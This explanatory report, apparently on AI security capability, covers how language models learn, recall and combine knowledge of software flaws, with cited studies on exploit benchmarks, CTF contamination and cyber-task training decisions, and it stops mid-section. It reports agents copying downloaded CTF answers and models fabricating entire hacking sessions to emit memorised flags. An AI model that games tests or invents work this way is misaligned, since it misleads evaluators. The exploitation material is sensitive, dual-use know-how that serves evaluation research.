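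Models do memorise some passages nearly word for word. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) finds that code models most often memorise software licences, which are standard legal notices repeated across many files. Memorisation was strongest for frequent, simple snippets and grew with model size, although the models also reproduced some unique code. A model might therefore memorise a popular proof-of-concept exploit copied into hundreds of repositories, but probably not one that a single researcher posted once. A model can learn a method without memorising any particular text, and the method also applies to programs that no advisory mentions.

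### Tracing an answer back to training text

If models learn methods from many texts at once, the documents behind a skill should look different from the documents behind a fact. The direct way to find them would be to delete one document, train the model again and see what changes. As *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains, this is usually impossible because of the computation it would take. Influence functions, a method from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. For a training document *x*, the influence is

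I(*x*) = −∇*f*(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*x*, θ).

Here θ is the model's weights, L(*x*, θ) is the loss on the document, and *f* is the log-probability of the model's answer. ∇ means a list of slopes, one for each weight. ∇L(*x*, θ) describes how training on the document would move the weights, and ∇*f* describes which movements would make the answer more likely. H describes how the slopes change as the weights move, and its inverse corrects the estimate for those changes. The document's score is positive if it moves the weights in a direction that makes the answer more likely.

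In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues applied the method to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They scored 5 million pretraining documents for their influence on 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model. The mathematical questions were simple, such as two-step arithmetic or finding the slope of a line between two points.

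For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero, although some of the answers appeared elsewhere in the 5 million documents. The most influential documents for mathematics often showed how to solve the same kind of problem with different numbers. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included a document that gave the method as a formula or in code.

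A document that influenced one slope question tended to influence the others, whereas most factual questions relied on separate sets of documents. Each document also influenced mathematical answers less than factual ones. Code influenced the mathematical answers more than its share of the data would predict, and pages from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, were ten times as common among the top documents as expected by chance.

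If security works like this, a model learns to spot an unchecked length from many documents, many of them ordinary programming pages, and removing any one of them would hardly matter. Its knowledge of a fact such as the version number of a flawed release would depend on a few specific pages.

But security is very different from two-step arithmetic, and the method has weaknesses even for arithmetic. Ruis and colleagues could score only a small sample of the pretraining data, since ranking all of it for a single question would take about as much computation as pretraining. The models might therefore have relied on rare documents outside the sample, though the team thinks this unlikely for such simple sums. The scores also only estimate each document's influence. In a check on fine-tuning data, removing the documents with the highest scores reduced accuracy more than removing the same number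 at random. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates poorly matched what happened when researchers changed the data.

### One exploit and a whole class of flaws

Suppose a corpus the size of Beam's, 23.8 trillion tokens, contains three pages about an obscure exploit and 5,000 about a common class of flaw, all evenly spread. The pages about the exploit are about 8 trillion tokens apart, many times the longest interval over which Chang and colleagues estimated a model could retain a fact. The pages about the class appear about every 5 billion tokens, well below their shortest estimate. They also describe the flaw in different words and in different programs, the kind of variety that made the biographies usable. So the model would probably forget the exploit and learn the class well.

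Five thousand is probably too low a count. Ordinary code that checks a length before copying also contributes, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) points out that models can learn from short runs of tokens in documents about something else. The reasoning doesn't cover every case, though. A class of flaw that occurs only in unusual industrial equipment may be described on no more pages than a single exploit. And a model can retain an obscure exploit if the model is very large or if the developer repeats the page that describes it in the training data.

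This contrast is an inference from research on other subjects. The experiments on exposure, forgetting and capacity used trivia, biographies and invented passages, and the work on methods used mathematics. Experiments with security text show that training on it adds security knowledge. Yu and colleagues continued training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on their curated documents and the security pages they had found in FineWeb. Its combined score on seven security benchmarks rose by 15.88%, more than with either collection alone. A combined score doesn't measure how many exposures any particular fact needed.

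There are also signs that models learn flaws as general patterns. *SoK* (2025) describes a test in which six models wrote code after seeing either a flawed function or its corrected version. The models reproduced flaws about as often in both cases, which suggests that the flaws came from training rather than the prompt. The rate varied sharply between classes of flaw. However, the test measured how often models write flawed code, and a model can repeat a mistake without knowing how an attacker would use it.

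Testing a model on vulnerabilities from before and after its training cut-off, the date at which its training data ends, is a more direct check on recall. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested whether an AI agent could reproduce 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, when given their patches but no internet access. Write-ups and exploit code for many of these flaws were public before the cut-off, so a model that relied on recall should have done better on the older ones. The agent reproduced 48.3% or 58.6% of the 58 older flaws, depending on the setting, and the study found no sign that the cut-off affected success. With only 42 newer flaws, it could have missed a moderate gap. *One Pipeline Does Not Fit All* (2026) reports similarly stable results for a system that reproduced 112 of 200 catalogued vulnerabilities.

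In *JavaVulBench* (2026), which tests whether models can detect flaws in Java programs, the four strongest commercial models did better on vulnerabilities published after their training cut-offs than on earlier ones. This is probably because the earlier vulnerabilities in the test were harder, which could also hide some benefit from recall.

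## How models combine and adapt what they know to new targets

A model that has learned what an unchecked length can cause still has to recognise one in a program nobody has written about. It may search the program for a class of flaw it knows, or start from a published flaw and look for similar ones. A single flaw is often of little use, so the model may also have to combine several. In each case, the model gets some of what it needs from its weights and has to read the rest from the target.

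### A known class of flaw in unfamiliar code

In April 2026 Carlini and colleagues described flaws that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model then available only to selected partners, had found in widely used software. One was in the file-sharing service of FreeBSD, an operating system. The service copied data from an incoming message into a space that held 96 bytes, after checking only that the data was shorter than 400 bytes. The mistake was 17 years old. It closely resembles Heartbleed, except that the program writes too much data instead of returning too much.

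The model could draw on its weights for the general rule that a program must compare an incoming length with the space available, but it had to get the two numbers from the code, along with the fact that an outsider could send the data. It worked without internet access, from the source code and a prompt that amounted to a request to find a vulnerability. It read the code, picked out possible flaws, and ran the program to test for them. Beforehand, the team had the model rank every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. Files that process raw data from the internet ranked high, which is the sort of judgement a model can learn in training and apply to any project.

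The same class of flaw can look very different from one program to the next. FFmpeg, the video library mentioned earlier, numbers the parts of each frame and reserves one number to mean "no part". If a frame has enough parts, the numbering reaches the reserved number, and the program then treats an empty place as a real part. In SQLite, a database engine, a field that normally holds a column number can also hold −1, which has a special meaning. Google Project Zero (2024) reported that an AI agent had found a function that did not handle −1. Both programs confused a reserved value with an ordinary number, and someone who knows to look for that mistake could find either flaw.

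Other flaws involve no forbidden operation. A login page that lets in the wrong person may run without errors, so the only sign of the flaw is that the code doesn't do what it was meant to do. Carlini and colleagues found that the model could reliably distinguish intended behaviour from actual behaviour. To find these flaws, the model draws mostly on knowledge of ordinary software, such as what a login page should do.

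### A variant of a published flaw

Programmers who make a mistake in one function often make it again in another, and a patch may correct only the first. Attackers continue to exploit variants of patched flaws, which Google Project Zero gives as a main reason for working with Google DeepMind to build Big Sleep, the agent that found the SQLite flaw.

The team collected recent changes to SQLite, gave the agent each one with its commit message, and asked it to look for related problems in the current code. The team thought this suited language models better than an open-ended search, because a known mistake gives them a specific theory to start from.

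In the successful run, the agent, which used Gemini 1.5 Pro, found the flaw partly by accident. It began with a vague hypothesis about one part of the code. Its first test failed because it relied on an extension missing from the team's copy of SQLite, so the agent looked for a built-in feature that would do the same job. The new test crashed the program, but because of a different flaw that was only loosely related to the code change the agent had started from. The agent explained the cause precisely only after the crash. Google Project Zero notes that human researchers often stumble on flaws this way too.

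The agent learned roughly where to look from the published change and what was wrong from the crash. Its knowledge of SQLite itself was already stored in the model, and probably came from manuals and forum posts. In some runs it used the right built-in feature immediately, without looking it up, and the team remarked that it seemed to know a lot more about SQLite than they did. The developers fixed the flaw on the day they received the report, before it reached an official release. The team then tried to rediscover the flaw by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, but did not find it in 150 processor-hours. They still thought that a fuzzer built specially for the target would probably do at least as well as their agent.

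Big Sleep soon found more flaws, and Çelebi (2025), in *Google unveils Big Sleep AI for vulnerability detection*, reports its first public batch of 20 in open-source software. The agent found and reproduced each one before people checked it. Google's *A summer of security* describes another SQLite flaw, known only to attackers until Big Sleep found it by starting from intelligence about them instead of from a patch.

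By 2026 Google was giving models the history of past flaws on a much larger scale. Its *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes a Gemini-based system that searches Chrome for flaws. The system found one more than 13 years old that could have let an attacker who had already taken over one part of the browser read local files. The team then added a knowledge base containing every catalogued Chrome vulnerability and the complete history of changes to Chrome's code, so that the models could reason beyond their training data. A model with this knowledge base doesn't need to remember any past Chrome flaw.

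### Several partial effects

Modern operating systems have layers of defence, so exploiting one flaw is often not enough. For example, Linux places its code and data at unpredictable addresses in memory, so an attacker who uses one flaw to overwrite memory doesn't know where to write. A second flaw that lets them read memory can reveal the address, and together the two may give full control of the machine.

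Carlini and colleagues have nearly a dozen examples in which Mythos Preview joined two, three or sometimes four Linux flaws in this way. The model has learned what each kind of partial effect is useful for and which defence it defeats, but the effects available and whether they fit together depend on the target. The model couldn't always make them fit. After several thousand scans of Linux, it had found many flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the remaining defences prevented it from building a working exploit for any of them.

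According to Carlini and colleagues, the techniques in these exploits were well understood, but the flaws and the way the model combined them were new. They add that most people who find and exploit flaws don't invent techniques either. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's exploit that may have gone beyond well-understood techniques. It targeted an already patched flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine and worked almost every time, whereas public exploits for the flaw worked only some of the time. Seunghyun Lee, a security researcher who helped create the paper's test, knew of no public information about the technique. Lee had privately discussed the same plan with someone who had written an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex.

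Attacking a whole network requires combining many more steps. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network with a 32-step path from first reconnaissance to full control, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the path in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

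### Inferring what no document states

If developers censor a fact from training data, a model might still work it out from hints in other documents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested this with geography. They gave five real cities invented names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city. The statements gave the city's distance and direction from known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, and none identified City 50337 as Paris.

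When the researchers asked what city each name stood for, the model gave the right answer 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning and with none of the statements in its prompt. It could also combine what it had inferred from the statements with what it already knew from pretraining. When it had to choose a typical local food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, it gave the correct one an average probability of 57%. The researchers call this inductive out-of-context reasoning. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites later, related work in which models could describe the behaviour that their fine-tuning had taught them, and treats this as inferring a pattern common to many training examples.

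A model might likewise infer a class of flaw from thousands of patches that add the same check, even if a developer deleted every article explaining it, but the experiment is weak evidence for an inference that complicated. Treutlein and colleagues used thousands of clean statements about one hidden fact, while real training data is full of irrelevant text. In another test, models that had learned simple arithmetic functions from examples of inputs and outputs beat the baseline by only 6% when asked to apply one function to the result of another. The researchers thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make such inferences about anything relevant to safety, though GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

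Models also have trouble combining facts they can recall separately. A model might recall that a mail program includes a certain library and that the library has a flaw, yet not immediately identify the mail program as affected. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) found this failure with questions about invented people. Their models answered 97% of questions about single facts correctly but could not reliably give the birth date of someone's closest friend. The researchers tried nine ways of adding training text that combined facts. This helped with new questions about the people in that text, but never with questions about anyone else.

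Greater size has helped only a little. Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2026), from the same series as the biography experiments, reports that silent two-step reasoning barely emerged in its largest runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens. Adding 500 tokens of other text to the prompt removed most of the advantage over guessing. The wording of the training text may be part of the reason. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) finds that fine-tuning usually stores a fact in a form the model can give as an answer, but the second step needs it in a form the model can reason about. Models combined facts written to suit the second step more often than facts they already knew.

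All of these failures occur when a model answers without writing out intermediate steps. An agent searching for flaws writes down the name of the library, then considers that library's flaws. The name is then in its context, so the agent doesn't have to make the connection silently. The failures are therefore a poor guide to what an agent can do with time and tools.

### Learning to combine skills

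A model that has mastered two skills separately may be unable to combine them, even when it writes out its reasoning. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills or only strengthens combinations it already produces occasionally.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. They first taught a model simple functions that transform strings of text. After reinforcement learning, the model could apply one function to the result of another in combinations it had not seen, including longer chains than any in training. The ability carried over to a different task, provided the model already had the basic skills for it. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these gains. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*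 reaches a similar conclusion with a small model that learned to rewrite strings of symbols. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even with many more attempts.

Other experiments found the opposite. For *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model only on one-step programming tasks and then tried four versions of reinforcement learning. With any of them, the model solved at most 1% of the two-step tasks, even with 64 attempts per task. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning taught models to solve arithmetic problems with three to five linked parts only if their earlier fine-tuning had included two-part problems. Without those examples, it brought no improvement, although the models could do each part separately. The paper acknowledges that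 this is in tension with the findings of Yuan and colleagues.

Part of the disagreement may come from how often a model succeeds before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning makes successful attempts more likely, so it can't help if there are none. In the *Irreducible Supervision* experiment, 512 attempts at each of 500 two-step tasks produced no correct program, whereas the pretrained model in the symbol experiment did succeed, though rarely. A commercial model probably has some success in security before reinforcement learning, because its pretraining text includes CTF write-ups and research posts in which people combine steps.

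How well models combine skills also depends on the kind of combination. *OMEGA* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning made models good at individual mathematical skills, but that they almost always failed when a problem required two together. Models seem to combine skills more easily in programming. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that models trained to write simulations of bouncing objects solved 60% to 70% of tasks with new combinations of features, such as a moving box with gravity. They solved almost no tasks with kinds of motion that required a new idea. The researchers think code makes combination easier because a program can join existing modules. Exploits are also programs assembled from parts, so the programming result may be the better guide to them, though neither study tested this on security tasks.

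In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained some models on single operations on data structures, such as inserting a number into a list, and others on whole sequences of operations. Models trained on single operations improved little on sequences, but those trained on sequences also got better at single operations or at least stayed as good at them. The difference was greatest on tasks that split into branches the model later had to merge. On these tasks, models trained on single operations scored close to 100% on those operations, but their scores on the full task soon fell to nearly zero as it grew longer.

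One cause is that errors compound. If a task has *n* steps, and a model gets each right with probability *p* regardless of the others, it completes the task with probability

*p*ⁿ.

A model with a 95% chance of completing each step finishes a 32-step task only 19% of the time. If it notices every error and can retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, its chance per step rises to 99.75% and it finishes the task 92% of the time. In practice, steps vary in difficulty and errors are often invisible, but the calculation suggests why models do so much better at security tasks when they can run the target. A crash or an error message, like the one that led Big Sleep to look for another feature, lets a model catch a mistake before building on it.

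He et al. identify a second cause, which retries don't remove. Each step changes the situation the model faces at the next step, and practice on isolated steps may never have covered that situation. Most of these experiments used small models and artificial tasks, so they explain why combination is difficult but don't establish a limit on what the largest models can do.

### The one-day experiment of 2024

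An early experiment on real software measured the ability to exploit a known flaw separately from the ability to find one. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 15 published flaws, mostly in web applications, reproduced on isolated machines. Given each flaw's catalogue description, an agent based on GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) in at least one of five attempts. Its success rate per attempt was 40%. Agents based on nine other models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, exploited none.

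Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited one flaw (7%). It identified the correct flaw in a third of the cases, so it struggled both to find the flaws and to exploit those it found. The agent took almost as many actions without a description as with one (21 against 24 on average). The researchers suspected that the limit on how much text the model could process at once had cut its search short.

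Eleven of the 15 flaws were published after GPT-4's training cut-off, so the model can't have remembered them from training. The agent exploited nine of those 11. But it could search the web, where it might have found more than the catalogue description, so the experiment doesn't show how much GPT-4 worked out for itself. With only 15 flaws, each success or failure also changes the success rate by almost seven percentage points.

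Models no longer need the description, which is the biggest change since then. Mythos Preview found the FreeBSD flaw without a description or internet access, then wrote a working exploit for it. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. Attackers had exploited all 12, but reports of the attacks appeared only after the models' training cut-offs. Each model had to find the flaw and exploit it. Mythos Preview succeeded on every contract within eight attempts, taking $35 million in simulated funds. These targets differ too much from those of 2024 for a direct comparison with the 7%, but models clearly depend less on a description than they did.

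It is harder to say how much of this comes from better models and how much from more searching. Epoch AI notes that the surge in reported flaws in spring 2026 coincided with a programme offering up to $100 million of free use of Mythos Preview. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if they had been used as heavily. In curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers but saw no entirely new classes of flaw. This is what one would expect from a model that searches new code very thoroughly for known classes of flaw.

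### Telling recall from reasoning

A high score on old targets may only mean that a model has memorized the answers. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit known Linux flaws, it referred to published walkthroughs in a few cases. Researchers can try to rule out memorization in several ways, though none is perfect.

The simplest way to keep a model from relying on remembered solutions is to test it on flaws published after its training cut-off, as Fang and colleagues partly did. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (2025) warns that information about a flaw can appear before its catalogue date, since attackers may already be using the flaw when its record comes out. A strict cut-off also excludes older flaws, which still matter because company networks often run old software. The paper suggests randomising the user names, passwords and file paths in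 each copy of a test, so that a remembered solution no longer fits. It also recommends planting distinctive strings in published tests to reveal later whether a model has trained on them.

Researchers can also write the tasks themselves and keep them private. *PentestEval* (2025) used target systems built for the study and gave every model the relevant facts about the vulnerabilities, to test how well models applied them. Models did not do consistently better on vulnerabilities published before their training cut-offs, which agrees with the results for Linux and Java in the previous section.

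A fully patched build, meaning the current version of a program with every published fix, is a stricter test because any flaw found there can't be one that the maintainers have already fixed. Someone else might know of it, as attackers did with the second SQLite flaw, but it is unlikely to be in a training corpus. The discovery may still depend heavily on a published flaw of the same kind, in which case the model has transferred what it learned rather than recalled the answer.

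Patched builds also help check whether an exploit uses the intended known flaw. ExploitBench, the test that Lee helped create, runs the exploit on both the vulnerable and the patched version. If both crash, the exploit isn't using that flaw. Some parts of the test also repeat the exploit with different memory layouts, so a model can't pass by copying a fixed address.

### What CTF write-ups do to scores

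Contamination, which means that a model was trained on a test or its solution, is a particular problem with CTF challenges because contestants publish so many write-ups. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) describes an extreme form in which a model invents an entire session with the target, including the target's responses, without ever connecting to it. The session ends with the hidden string, which the model memorized in training.

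*CTFusion* (2026) tries to measure the effect of recall by entering agents in live competitions, for which no solutions exist yet. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) reports that agents in that work solved 14.4% of the challenges in a widely reused collection but only 6.3% of the live ones. The live challenges may have been harder, so recall may not account for the whole gap. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports a more direct measure from CTFusion, which identified 71 cases of memorisation and found that removing them lowered the average success rate by 29%.

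An agent with web access can look up a solution instead of recalling it. In the same work, web search raised one agent's score from 12.59% to 24.07%, and several of the strings it submitted came from public solutions. In some of these runs, agents downloaded write-ups and copied the answers. A final score doesn't reveal this, so *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* argues for examining the full record of each attempt.

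Models don't always do better on challenges with published solutions. *AICrypto* (2025) compares 85 cryptography challenges that had official solutions online with 65 that had none, and models tended to do worse on the first group. Those challenges may have been harder, and the comparison covers only official solutions, not contestants' write-ups. Still, the result suggests that the amount of contamination varies a great deal between collections, so a correction measured on one can't simply be applied to the others.

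### Why deleting known exploits isn't enough

In the 2024 experiment, the GPT-4 agent exploited 13 flaws, nine of which were published after the model's training cut-off. Removing every published exploit from the training data would therefore have removed nothing about those nine. The agent also received descriptions of all 13 flaws in its prompt.

Deleting exploits from the training text would help even less against the newer methods. Nobody had published an exploit for the FreeBSD flaw, so there was none to delete. When a model searches for variants, the user supplies the published flaw, as Google does with Chrome's entire history. When a model combines partial effects, it finds them in the target. To hinder any of these methods, a developer would have to remove knowledge of vulnerability classes and exploitation techniques, along with much of the programming knowledge that lets a model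 apply them.

Deleting exploits might still do some harm to a model's general ability, because each exploit is a worked example of a technique and a large enough deletion could leave too few to learn from. None of the experiments described here measured how large that deletion would have to be, and the model would continue to learn many of the same lessons from textbooks and patches.

Contamination can mislead developers who filter CTF write-ups out of the training data. A model trained without them would probably score lower on old CTF challenges because it could no longer remember the answers. If the gap that CTFusion found were entirely due to recall, the score on the reused collection could fall from 14.4% to 6.3% while the score on live challenges stayed the same. A developer who tested only on old challenges would conclude that the filter had removed more than half of the model's ability,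 even though the model was still just as capable against new targets.

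## What happens when developers leave cyber tasks out of training

CTF write-ups reach a model as text during pretraining, but developers can also turn them into post-training exercises in which the model practises breaking into a system. Developers who want a model to be less capable of cyberattacks can leave such tasks out. This is much easier than filtering trillions of tokens, because developers already choose which tasks to use in post-training. Anthropic left cyber tasks out for two models in 2026, and the second was far better than the first at finding and exploiting flaws.

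### What post-training and tools add

A model that has only been pretrained has learned from accounts of attacks but has never attempted one. Most of those accounts describe finished work. An advisory, for example, gives the flaw and the fix but leaves out the failed searches that came before. A base model that continues such an account will produce whatever usually comes next in a success story, whether or not it is true of the target. The invented hacking sessions described earlier, in which a model wrote the target's replies itself, are an extreme example.

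Reinforcement learning on programming tasks counteracts the omission of cyber tasks, even if none of those programming tasks involves security. The model has to repair a faulty program, and training reinforces everything it did in the attempts that passed the tests. Many successful attempts include a mistake, an error message and a second try, so the model also learns to check its work and to carry on after a failure.

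Tools supply the feedback these habits depend on. Without tools, a model can guess that the repeating program doesn't check the stated length. If it can run the program, it can test that guess by sending "hello" with a false length and seeing whether extra letters come back. If they don't, there must be a check somewhere, and the model can return to the code with a better idea of what to look for. Carlini and colleagues let Mythos Preview test its guesses this way, using debuggers and adding its own debugging code. They also relied on AddressSanitizer, a tool that reports when a program accesses memory it shouldn't. All 112 flaws they reported to Firefox's developers after testing an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, were real.

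ExploitBench, which breaks the work of building an exploit into 16 intermediate results, gives a rough measure of persistence. Each model attempts the tasks both with and without automatic messages telling it to keep trying if it stops early. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 averaged 9.62 results without these messages and 10.14 with them. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 5.02 and 5.45, according to Anthropic's system card, while the older Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse with the messages. So the newer models don't seem to lose much by giving up too soon.

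Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026) also describes this kind of thoroughness in work unrelated to security. An engineer at a trading firm used the model to build a data feed for a new exchange. There was no live feed to check the result against, so the model built its own test software. People looking for flaws in an unfamiliar program often have to build their own test software too.

### Turning write-ups into practice

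*Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that models can gain hacking skill from text. The team wanted to train agents on records of other agents solving CTF challenges, but organisers usually take the vulnerable systems offline soon after a competition. The write-ups remain available, so the team used them to simulate the missing systems.

One copy of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, played the contestant and saw only the challenge. Another copy played the contestant's computer. It had the write-up and the correct answer, so it could make up plausible responses to each command and give a small hint when the contestant was stuck. The team started with 6,188 write-ups, excluding any from the competitions they planned to use for testing. They kept only transcripts in which the contestant found the right hidden string, and had 9,464 after removing very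 long ones.

They then fine-tuned several open-weight models on the transcripts. The largest, Qwen3-32B, solved 71 of 323 test challenges (22.0%) before fine-tuning and 108 (33.4%) afterwards. Its score rose from 65.9% to 82.4% on high-school challenges, from 4.7% to 13.5% on university-level ones, and from 5.0% to 17.5% on professional ones. The professional set has only 40 challenges, of which the model solved two before fine-tuning and seven afterwards.

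Only part of the gain came from the write-ups. The transcripts used the same format as the test, so the models learned the format too. They also learned from DeepSeek-V3's reasoning, and the trained Qwen3-32B performed about as well as DeepSeek-V3. But the write-ups did contribute something DeepSeek-V3 lacked, since the contestant struggled to find the hidden string without hints drawn from them.

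Variety in the training data mattered, as it did in the biography experiments. When Zhuo and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on a tenth of the challenges, it scored 58.2% on the high-school set, slightly below its 60.4% with no extra training. With all the challenges, it scored 73.6%. Using three different transcripts of each challenge instead of one raised the model's score on the university set from 5.7% to 9.9%.

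The experiment also gives limited evidence on whether post-training expands what a model can do or only makes it succeed sooner. On the university set, the trained 14-billion-parameter model solved 7.7% of the challenges with one attempt each, while the untrained version solved 3.0% with two. The trained model was still ahead after five attempts, but that is too few to show whether the untrained version would eventually catch up.

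Zhuo and colleagues also tested whether practice on programming alone makes models good at security, which would make transcripts like these unnecessary. They used two models that other researchers had trained as software-engineering agents. The 7-billion-parameter model solved none of the challenges. The 32-billion-parameter model solved 12.7%, compared with 23.2% for a general-purpose model of the same size. The team concluded that debugging skill doesn't transfer to security.

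That conclusion seems too broad. The smaller agent had trouble following instructions, which suggests that its training had been so narrow that it could do little else. The larger agent was built from a coding model, not from the general-purpose model that beat it, so the gap between them can't be attributed to the agent's training alone. After fine-tuning on the transcripts, the larger agent solved 26.3% of the challenges, close to the general-purpose model's 27.9%. The results show that training a small model heavily on one kind of programming task can make it worse at security, but they are much weaker evidence about large models trained on many kinds of work.

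### Anthropic's models from April to July 2026

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, Carlini and colleagues wrote that the company had not explicitly trained the model to have its security capabilities. They attributed these capabilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and noted that the improvements that make a model better at fixing vulnerabilities also make it better at exploiting them.

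Mythos Preview was a large improvement over the previous generation. Given the same flaws in Firefox 147, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. On CyberGym, where a model must reproduce a known flaw from a short description, Anthropic reports a rise from 67% to 83%. Epoch AI looked at about fifteen security benchmarks and also judged the model a major advance in developing exploits. The AI Security Institute found continued improvement on CTF challenges but a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. This is roughly what one would expect if the gains came from autonomy, since long attacks depend on it most.

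A model may have been trained on some cyber tasks even if nobody explicitly trained it to have cyber capabilities. A large collection of programming exercises could include some security puzzles without anyone intending to produce an expert attacker. The statement that Mythos Preview was not explicitly trained to have its cyber capabilities therefore does not rule out some practice on cyber tasks.

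About a week later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and went further. In the announcement, reproduced in the forum post *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*, the company said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's security capabilities during training, meaning it tried to lower them while leaving other skills alone. It did not explain how. Removing text, changing the mix of tasks and unlearning would all fit the description. The statement describes only an attempt, though the trade publication ITPro took it to mean that Anthropic had actively toned the model down.

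Most of the scores are consistent with a modest effect. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, an outside summary of the system card, gives Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 the same score on a set of CTF challenges (96%) and nearly the same on CyberGym (73% and 74%). Full exploits of Firefox 147 rose only from 0.8% to 1.2% of attempts. Anthropic described Opus 4.7 as a notable improvement in advanced software engineering, so coding skill rose while most security scores barely moved, as we would expect if the reduction had succeeded.

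A small upgrade could also produce this result, particularly on a CTF test with almost no room left for improvement. Partial success against Firefox did increase, from 22.8% of attempts to 45.2%, or to 35.2% according to the later card for Opus 4.8. When Cheng and colleagues tested models on smart contracts, only Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview could exploit one of the 12. Measuring the effect of the reduction would require comparing Opus 4.7 with a version trained without the reduction, and Anthropic has published no such comparison.

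Anthropic states that it intentionally avoided training Opus 4.8, released in May, and Opus 5, released in July, on cyber tasks. Opus 4.8 still did better than Opus 4.7 on most tests. It scored 78.8% on CyberGym, compared with 73.1% for Opus 4.7, and produced full Firefox exploits in 8.8% of attempts, compared with 1.2%. The two were about equal on a test of finding new flaws. Some of the improvement could be recovery, if Anthropic's effort to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber abilities worked and wasn't repeated for Opus 4.8. The change from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is easier to interpret because Anthropic describes the same policy for both.

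### Four tests of three models

Anthropic compared Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 with Mythos 5, its strongest model when Opus 5 came out. Mythos 5 is the same model as Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic (2026) released to the public with extra safeguards. Anthropic turned off its safeguards for all four tests below, so the scores reflect what the models can do rather than what they would do for an ordinary user.

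ExploitBench uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch, and must build an exploit. A complete exploit lets the attacker run any code they choose. Software checks the results without human judgement.

OSS-Fuzz is Anthropic's own test, named after the Google project that supplies its programs. It is the only one of the four tests that mainly measures whether a model can find flaws by itself. The model gets a fully patched version of an open-source program and a starting point, with no hint about what might be wrong. The test has about 830 starting points across 228 projects. A crash caused by misuse of memory earns the lowest score, and taking control of what the program does next earns the highest.

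In the Firefox 147 test, the model starts with 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 found in Firefox's JavaScript engine. It must choose a promising crash and turn it into an exploit that reads and copies a secret. An attempt earns partial credit if it gains control of a register, a small store inside the processor that holds a value the program is working on. Each model makes 250 attempts. The test leaves out some of the browser's other defences, so a full exploit here would not be enough to take over a real user's computer.

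Anthropic used nine scenarios from CyScenarioBench, a benchmark from the security company Irregular that simulates whole operations against networks. The model has to plan several stages that depend on one another, recover from errors and cope with monitoring that reacts to its actions. Irregular wrote the scenarios from scratch and keeps them private, so no model can have trained on published solutions.

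| Test | Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| ExploitBench | Average results out of 16, with encouragement | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 |
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets with any score | 38.5% | 79.4% | about 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets with the top score | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147 | Attempts with at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
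| Firefox 147 | Full exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| CyScenarioBench | Challenges completed, on average | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

The ExploitBench totals count repeated attempts, so Opus 5's 99 exploits target at most 41 different flaws.

### Where the rise came from

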